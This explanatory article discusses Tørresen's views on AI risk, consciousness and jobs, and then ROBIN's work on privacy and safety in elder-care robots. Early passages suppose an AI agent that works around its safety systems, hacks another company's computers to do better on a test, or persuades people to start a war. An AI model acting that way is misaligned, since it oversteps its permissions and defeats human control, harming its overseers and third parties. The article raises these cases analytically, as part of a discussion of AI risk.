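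Past technology is also a flawed guide because an AI agent can pick steps that its designers never considered, whereas a reactor does not choose its actions or look for a way around its safety systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* separates the usual problems of new technology from the more fundamental fear that AI and robotics may end human control of the Earth. Experience with reactors and e-mail viruses is evidence about the usual problems.

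The clean record in premise 2 has another weakness, because nobody could look back on human extinction. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each face a 1% risk of extinction in a century, and another 1,000 that each face a 50% risk. After a century, about 990 of the first group and 500 of the second are left. All the survivors see a history without extinction, so they cannot tell from that history alone which group they belong to. Some philosophers reply that survival is evidence of low risk, since more civilisations survive in the first group. The objection is also weaker for catastrophes that leave survivors. People would remember those, so their absence from the record is some evidence that the risk is low.

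Tørresen could reply to these objections that he qualifies his claim with "probably" and wants operators to be able to limit a robot's autonomy. On whether robots might try to enslave people, he writes that the worst scenarios are still far off, "yet there is reason to be alert". In an undated interview with Innomag, a Norwegian online magazine, he called himself "more optimistic than pessimistic" but warned against taking humans out of the loop too quickly where autonomous systems interact. Limits on autonomy help against both misuse and loss of control, so most of his practical advice holds even if he has ranked the two dangers wrongly.

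The reply is only partly convincing. The dangers he lists after "reason to be alert" are accidental injury, leaked recordings, hacking and burglary, none of which involves a machine that works around its limits. His power plant scenario also describes a disaster without misuse, which fits poorly with his ranking. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers to do better on a test, without being told to, would fit poorly too, because that would be a failure of control rather than misuse.

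Researchers in Oslo still disagree with campaigners about whether AI could cause human extinction. In forskning.no's *Blir KI vår dommedag?* (2026), an article produced by the University of Oslo, the AI researcher Ingrid Glad brought together a group of colleagues, none of whom believed that AI would wipe out humanity. Glad could not imagine how it would happen. Nuclear weapons are not connected to the internet, but Ludvig Lilleby Johansson, founder of the organisation Tryggere KI ("Safer AI"), suggested that AI might persuade people to start a war. This scenario does not fit neatly into Tørresen's division, because people would fire the weapons but AI would have persuaded them to do so.

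### Whether robots can be conscious

Tørresen expects robots to behave like humans without having human consciousness. His first reason is that the AI of the time showed no sign of consciousness. His second, one of several arguments he reports from other researchers, is that consciousness can exist only in biological matter.

The argument based on current AI can only support a claim about the near future, and it weakens as the technology changes. Tørresen seems to have noticed this. In 2014 he wrote that artificial consciousness seemed unlikely, and in 2018 that it seemed unlikely "anytime soon". He added that robots could become very good at imitating consciousness.

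If the argument from biology is right, no amount of progress in computing will make a robot conscious. Functionalists reject this argument, and no experiment has settled the dispute. They hold that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not on what it is made of. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that send the same signals. The person would behave as before, and it is hard to say at which chip the experience would fade. Defenders of the biological view answer that copying the signals may not be enough to produce consciousness, just as a computer simulation of a storm makes nothing wet.

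Tørresen told Innomag that consciousness is uniquely human and means "having knowledge about oneself". But in the review he describes robots with internal models of themselves, and calls knowledge about one's self "private self-awareness". By the definition he gave Innomag, such robots would already be conscious. The biological argument doesn't make consciousness uniquely human either, because animals also consist of biological matter.

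He could avoid the contradiction by separating self-knowledge from experience. A robot that tracks its battery and its arm's position has knowledge about itself, but need not feel anything. If consciousness means feeling, however, good imitation is a problem for his view too, because nobody could tell from a robot's behaviour whether he was right.

### Jobs, skills and expert forecasts

Tørresen's views on how AI would affect jobs changed more than his views on catastrophic risk. In 2014 he wrote that people had feared for decades that automation would cause unemployment, but that technology had created far more jobs than it had destroyed. He expected AI to make industry more efficient without replacing all employees.

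In 2018 he still made this argument, but he also cited reports that predicted an overall loss of jobs in the near future, and economists who distrusted those reports. He wrote that fewer jobs and shorter hours could enrich a small elite, and that governments that rely on taxing labour could struggle to pay for social security. He mentioned a universal basic income and a tax on robots as possible responses, although the European Parliament had rejected the tax. He no longer relied only on the past when discussing jobs, but he did not similarly revise his argument about catastrophe, which also relies on something not having happened yet.

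In 2018 Tørresen adds a new topic, the loss of human skills. As machines make things faster and more accurately than people, and computers give advice, people have less need to train their memory, reasoning and judgement. He warns that it would then be hard to take over if the technology failed. This affects his safety proposals, because operators need the skills that automation weakens to review a machine's decisions or take control. He therefore wants people to keep training so that they can judge automatic decisions for themselves. In the Innomag interview he presented the same development as an advantage, because technology lets less educated people do advanced jobs.

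Tørresen's review also cites expert forecasts, which are absent from the 2014 text. They come from a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013, inviting 549 researchers and receiving 170 responses (31%). Respondents estimated when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave such a machine a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, and expected superintelligence less than 30 years after its arrival. Respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three.

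Tørresen cautions that experts' predictions are often wrong. The median answer could be off in either direction, so AI could arrive sooner or turn out worse than predicted. The survey also does not distinguish between misuse and loss of control, since either could lead to a "bad" outcome.

The Müller and Bostrom survey is now a historical document, since its respondents answered about ten years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Newer forecasts are comparable with it only if they use the same milestone. A newer survey might, for example, use the point when AI beats the best professionals at all office work. That standard is higher than Müller and Bostrom's, which was based on a typical person, but it leaves out physical work, so the same date would mean something different.

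### The same risks in 2024

Tørresen made his arguments about AI risk by 2018, before chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use. His 2024 tutorial lists the same risks as the review, still with question marks. He also mentions the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, Geoffrey Hinton's warning as he left Google, and the EU's AI Act, without judging any of them. He is more definite about care robots, arguing that developers should focus at least as much on improving people's quality of life as on cutting costs.

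## Care robots: privacy, perceived safety and law

A robot can call for help after a fall only if it detects the fall, so it has to observe its user even when nothing is wrong. Better sensors reveal more about when that person eats, sleeps and has visitors. This privacy problem made ethics part of the laboratory work at ROBIN.

In his 2024 tutorial, Tørresen lists privacy, security and safety as ethical concerns with care robots. These concerns overlap, because someone who hacks a robot could steal its recordings and take control of its arm. Besides passwords, he proposes a separate module that assesses the situation before the robot acts. The module might, for example, refuse a remote command to drive away while someone is leaning on the robot. His fourth concern, which no component can prevent, is that people may lose contact with other humans.

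### MECS and the safety alarm robot

From 2015 to 2021 the Research Council of Norway funded ROBIN's Multimodal Elderly Care Systems project (MECS), which aimed to develop a mobile robot that could learn what normally happens in a home and predict events such as falls. According to Robot House, a research facility at the University of Hertfordshire that hosted some of the experiments, the project was also meant to show the benefits, including privacy, of putting sensors on a robot instead of installing them in the home.

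Unlike a ceiling camera, a robot can leave the bedroom when a resident tells it to, but it may then miss a fall there. It can also enter rooms where nobody would have agreed to a camera. In *Privacy at Home*, Schulz, Herstad and Holone treat privacy as a boundary that residents negotiate with the robot and its sensors. They discuss three dilemmas: turning sensors on and off, robots that see through walls, and machine learning. A closed door normally keeps others from looking in, but it doesn't block a sensor that works through walls.

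MECS began without a particular robot in mind, so the researchers first explored what older people understood a robot to be. *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (Khaksar, Saplacan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the participants were reluctant to use large robots or robots that would watch them. They liked the robot dog Aibo and the small humanoid NAO, but saw no use for them except as company. They preferred finished products to research prototypes, and robots that served them to robots that monitored their health. The team then gave participants robot vacuum cleaners to use at home for a month.

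These answers posed a problem for the project, since a safety alarm robot has to monitor people. Older people might still accept one, because someone may change their mind after a serious fall. The answers suggest that a robot is more welcome if it also does something useful around the house.

### Sensors that reveal less

Tørresen recommends using sensors that collect less identifying information and processing the data on the robot instead of sending it over the internet. MECS tried thermal cameras and ultra-wideband radar, which sends out short radio pulses and detects movement from the echoes without taking a picture.

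In the University of Oslo's list of MECS results, Farzan Majeed Noori describes a radar experiment. Participants sat on a sofa, exercised until their heart rate passed 140 beats a minute, and then lay on the floor in front of the sensors until it returned to normal. Two types of neural network distinguished normal from abnormal situations with 95% and 98% accuracy.

Those figures are good for a sensor that cannot see a face, but a home is more demanding. If the robot made one judgement a minute and got 2% of the normal minutes wrong, it would raise about 29 false alarms a day (0.02 × 1,440). Waiting for several warnings in a row could reduce false alarms but would delay help. The participants also lay down deliberately in front of the sensors, whereas a person who faints may end up behind a table. Noori concludes more cautiously in a 2023 doctoral thesis that such a system is probably good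 enough to assist care staff.

In a related 2021 study, the group recognised activities from radar data with 99.6% accuracy. The study used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests a network on each part after training it on the other four. If several parts contain recordings of the same person, the result does not show how well the system would work for someone new.

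The trade-off between usefulness and privacy can be defined as follows. Usefulness is how well a sensor lets the robot do its job, measured for example by the share of falls it detects and the number of false alarms. Privacy is how little the sensor reveals beyond what the job requires. As with DyRET's speed and stability, improving one can worsen the other. Baselizadeh, Saplacan Lindblom and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Vision-Based Sensors for Human Monitoring in Care Robots*, examined cameras and similar sensors in terms of this trade-off. The common types differ roughly like this:

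| Sensor | What the robot can use | What the data may still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Faces, objects, gestures, falls | Identity, visitors, papers on a table |
| Depth camera | Body position and distance | Daily routine, body shape, gait |
| Thermal camera | People in the dark | Fever and other signs of illness |
| Ultra-wideband radar | Movement and pulse | Activity and heart rate |

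People do not necessarily notice what a sensor reveals. In a user study reported in *Privacy Risks of Robot Vision* (Huang, Pan and Bennewitz, 2025), most respondents considered depth images safe for privacy. Yet *Video Sensors*, a page from the University of Oslo's MECS project, suggests using depth cameras to record an older person's daily activities over time, to help with diet and medication. Relatives and care staff know who lives in the flat, so they can tell whose activities these are even if a stranger might not recognise anyone in the images. Radar has a similar weakness because it can measure heart rate, which is health information and so especially sensitive under European data protection law.

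Developers also need recordings from such sensors to train their systems. Baselizadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2024) therefore published PriMA-Care, a dataset in which 17 people perform 27 activities in front of 10 sensors chosen to protect privacy.

### Three privacy paradoxes

*Machine Excellence Tradeoffs to Ethical and Legal Perspectives* (2023), which Tørresen wrote with Diana Saplacan Lindblom, Adel Baselizadeh and the lawyer Tobias Mahler, concerns the conflict between a robot's performance and its users' rights. The University of Oslo's overview of ROBIN draws three privacy paradoxes from it:

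- **Amount of data.** The more data developers use, the less data the finished system needs.
- **Sensors.** More sensors make the robot more accurate and safer, although they also record more.
- **Consent.** A robot that knows its user acts better and more safely, just as people adapt to friends they know well.

The paradox about the amount of data means that the burden of being recorded moves from users to the people who take part in development. This can be worthwhile, since recording a few consenting volunteers may spare thousands of users, but only if the volunteers resemble the users. A robot trained on students may still have to record an 85-year-old at home to learn how they get out of a chair.

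The overview compares consent for care robots to consent for website cookies, which make a page easier to use. This understates the pressure to agree, because someone who refuses to let a care robot learn about them may get a less safe robot, whereas rejecting cookies only makes a page less convenient.

Consent in a home is also hard to settle permanently. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) points out that residents' mental abilities change, staff rotate and relatives visit. Some people feel safer when a robot monitors them, while others reject sensors even where they could help. The paper recommends cautious default settings that users can see and easily reverse.

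In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025), people connected with care homes put privacy before personalisation because they feared data leaks and distrusted the robot's abilities. One relative said that the robot "shouldn't get too personal", and a resident wanted it to ask permission before entering a room.

ROBIN's overview describes further trade-offs, for example between being too slow and being sloppy. Better engineering can sometimes ease them. In a 2023 experiment by Baselizadeh, Tørresen and others, a robot followed a person's hand while a second robot arm supported the hand so that its movement could be repeated exactly. The robot reacted 13.8% faster when it followed the hand's predicted position instead of its current one. The team kept the prediction model fast enough to run on the robot itself, so the data would not have to leave the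 home.

### VIROS: working with lawyers

Mahler and Lee Bygrave, both law professors in Oslo, worked with ROBIN on the project Vulnerability in the Robot Society (VIROS). Bygrave led it with Mahler's help, and Tørresen was responsible for ROBIN's part. The project's entry in Cristin, Norway's national research register, lists a total budget of 25.1 million kroner and a period from October 2019 to December 2023, while ROBIN's overview lists 2024 as the end year. The Research Council of Norway funded this project too.

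University of Oslo's *About the project* sets out three hypotheses:

- Moving robots from factories into homes requires designers and regulators to rethink security, privacy and safety.
- "Soft law", such as guidelines and voluntary standards, is particularly suited to a field that changes quickly, but legislation may have to set some basic requirements.
- Careful choices of hardware and software can substantially reduce the risks.

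A factory can put a fence around a robot and train everyone who works near it, but neither is possible in a home with visiting grandchildren. Soft law is easier to update than legislation, but manufacturers can ignore it. ROBIN's work on sensors shows how much careful technical choices can achieve, but the law must still settle who may see a radar's data and how long a municipality may keep them.

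Early in the project, the team found that the EU's Medical Device Regulation did not adequately cover some risks of healthcare robots, particularly to mental health, and recommended revising it. According to the University of Oslo, Mona Naomi Lintvedt also looked for regulatory gaps in her doctoral research on privacy between humans and robots, which Bygrave supervised and Tørresen co-supervised.

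The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also affects care robots. Tørresen's tutorial mentions that it prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The MECS page on video sensors suggests that a robot could analyse facial expressions and play music when its user is sad. A resident's home is not normally a workplace, but a care home is one for its staff, and the robot's camera would see them too. The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety purposes, but playing music to cheer someone up would probably not count as either.

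### Physical and perceived safety

Physical safety concerns whether a robot can injure somebody, which depends on things like its weight, speed and force. Perceived safety is how safe people feel near the robot, which can differ from how safe they are. People may be frightened of a robot even if it always stops in time. An unsteady person may also be tempted to lean on a robot because it looks friendly, and this may be more dangerous because nobody expects harm.

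Meijer, Saplacan Lindblom and colleagues (2025) studied how the look and feel of a robot's gripper affect perceived safety. The title of their paper begins with the quotation "The Wooden Gripper Was Warmer and Made the Robot Less Threatening". ROBIN's overview recommends soft materials for physical safety. Wood is hard, so a wooden gripper may make a robot less threatening without making a collision less painful. Designers therefore need to test both perceived and physical safety.

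In the MECS project, Trenton Schulz applied the film animation principle of "slow in, slow out" to a robot, so that it sped up and slowed down gradually. Participants in a pilot study noticed the difference from ordinary robot movement.

Tørresen argues in the abstract of a talk that people act largely by intuition, and that robots near them should take this into account. In *Seeing Meaning*, van Otterdijk, Laeng and colleagues (2025) examined how a robot's matching speech and gestures affect people's intuitive understanding of what it intends to do. If a robot says it is going to the kitchen but points to the bedroom, a person in the hallway does not know which way to step. In a 2024 study of expressive robot behaviour, members of the same team measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort. This can detect effort that people do not report in a questionnaire. However, clear speech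 and gestures can also make people trust a robot that is about to make a mistake.

### What 20 European projects covered

VIROS and MECS also supported a review of 20 projects on robots for older people. Khaksar, Saplacan Lindblom, Bygrave and Tørresen released it as a preprint in 2023 and published a version in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in 2025. They excluded robots meant only for entertainment or companionship. Two of the four researchers assigned 1,202 labels to the contents of the projects' main publications, covering at least two from each project. One of the two then sorted the labels into 47 categories and a few broad themes.

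| Topic in the 2023 version | Projects (of 20) |
|---|---|
| What the robot should be able to do | 17 |
| The robot as a future product | 17 |
| Social isolation | 11 |
| Economic motives, such as cheaper care | 10 |
| Ethics, in some depth | 9 |
| Physical safety | 8 |
| Long-term monitoring of the user | 8 |
| The user's autonomy | 3 |
| Legal issues as a specific focus | 1 |

No project addressed physical, psychological and social safety together. Khaksar and colleagues conclude that developers focus too much on robots as products and not enough on their role in care. They put wellbeing before economic gain, though they also promise "increased market share" at the end. They want older people involved throughout the design process, and more attention given to ethics, law and the meaning of terms such as dignity. They also call for standards that let robots communicate with each other.

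MECS and VIROS are among the 20 projects, so the researchers were partly reviewing their own work. Including these two makes the field look better. Without them, seven of 18 projects dealt with ethics in some depth, six with physical safety and none specifically with law. The counts cover only what the projects wrote about in the selected publications, and a team may have dealt with an ethical problem without publishing anything on it.

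### Living with a robot

The 20 projects tested their robots mainly in experimental set-ups, field experiments and test homes. ExCITE was an exception and lent a video-call robot called Giraff to healthy volunteers in Italy, Spain and Sweden for up to a year. The feedback was very positive, but participants needed time to get used to the robot. A short laboratory meeting therefore partly measures people's reactions to an unfamiliar robot. It cannot show whether their fear would fade, whether they would forget that the sensors were on, or whether their children would visit less often.

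Small samples can also miss uncommon problems. If one person in ten reacts badly to a robot, a study with 17 participants has a 17% chance of including nobody who does (0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17). The real chance may be higher, because people who dislike robots are less likely to volunteer.

Whether robots reduce human contact is particularly hard to study in a laboratory. Khaksar and colleagues warn that families and society could use robots as an excuse to neglect older people, believing that a machine is meeting their needs. A nurse who brings medicine also talks to the patient and may notice that something is wrong. If a robot delivers the medicine instead, that conversation is lost unless somebody makes time for it. But many of the projects aimed to use robots to reduce loneliness, for instance through video calls with relatives.

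Tørresen replies that robots can improve people's dignity by making them less dependent on others. In his tutorial he asks whether people would like to be surrounded by robots rather than humans, and then whether they would like to manage personal care, eating and transport independently with some help from robots. He answers yes to the second question, depending on how easy the robot is to use, how well it works and, to some extent, how it looks.

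This is convincing for tasks such as washing, where some people would rather use a machine than need another person's help. But independence doesn't rule out loneliness, because someone can be independent and still see nobody all week. The review he co-wrote also links dignity to caregivers who notice subtle cues and make people feel valued, which a robot can't replace. Much depends on whether the working time saved by robots allows staff to spend more time with residents or leads a municipality to cut their jobs. Tørresen acknowledges that politicians and society decide this as much as technology companies do, and wants researchers to contribute to a balanced public debate.

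### Tutorials, a special issue and NENT

Since 2020 Tørresen has taught ethics tutorials at technical conferences to reach people who design such systems. One of the first was at GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation. Others covered robots or software that builds profiles of its users. Mahler and Yueh-Hsuan Weng, a researcher in robot law and ethics, helped with a tutorial at the robotics conference IROS in 2022. The ELLIIT biography gives a total of 21 tutorials in ten years, but no figure for those about ethics.

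In 2025 Tørresen, Weng and four others edited a special issue of *IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine* on the ethical and legal aspects of robotics and on users' perspectives. Weng and Tørresen also contributed a paper with three colleagues, *Bridging Ethics and Reality*, on combining thought experiments with empirical findings in robot ethics. The two methods can compensate for each other's weaknesses. A thought experiment can isolate one conflict, for example by assuming that a patient understands the risk of refusing medicine. A study with real patients can show how often they do understand it, but not whether a robot should respect their refusal.

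Tørresen belongs to a working group on research ethics for AI on Norway's National Committee for Research Ethics in Science and Technology (NENT). The committee published a report on AI in Norwegian in 2019 and in English in October 2020, after input from research institutions. The report sets out nine considerations under three characteristics of AI: AI imitates, replaces and extends human action and judgement; it has many uses; and it uses and produces large amounts of data.

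Some of the committee's considerations resemble the criteria in Tørresen's 2018 review. The committee notes that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems become more adaptive, autonomous and complex. It wants people to be able to trace where data comes from and how a system reaches its decisions, and it asks researchers to recognise uncertainty in how they train and use AI. It also describes the same privacy conflict that ROBIN faced with care robots, since machine learning requires as much data as possible while protecting privacy means using as little as possible. Saplacan Lindblom presented the group's research on social and assistive robots to the committee in 2022.
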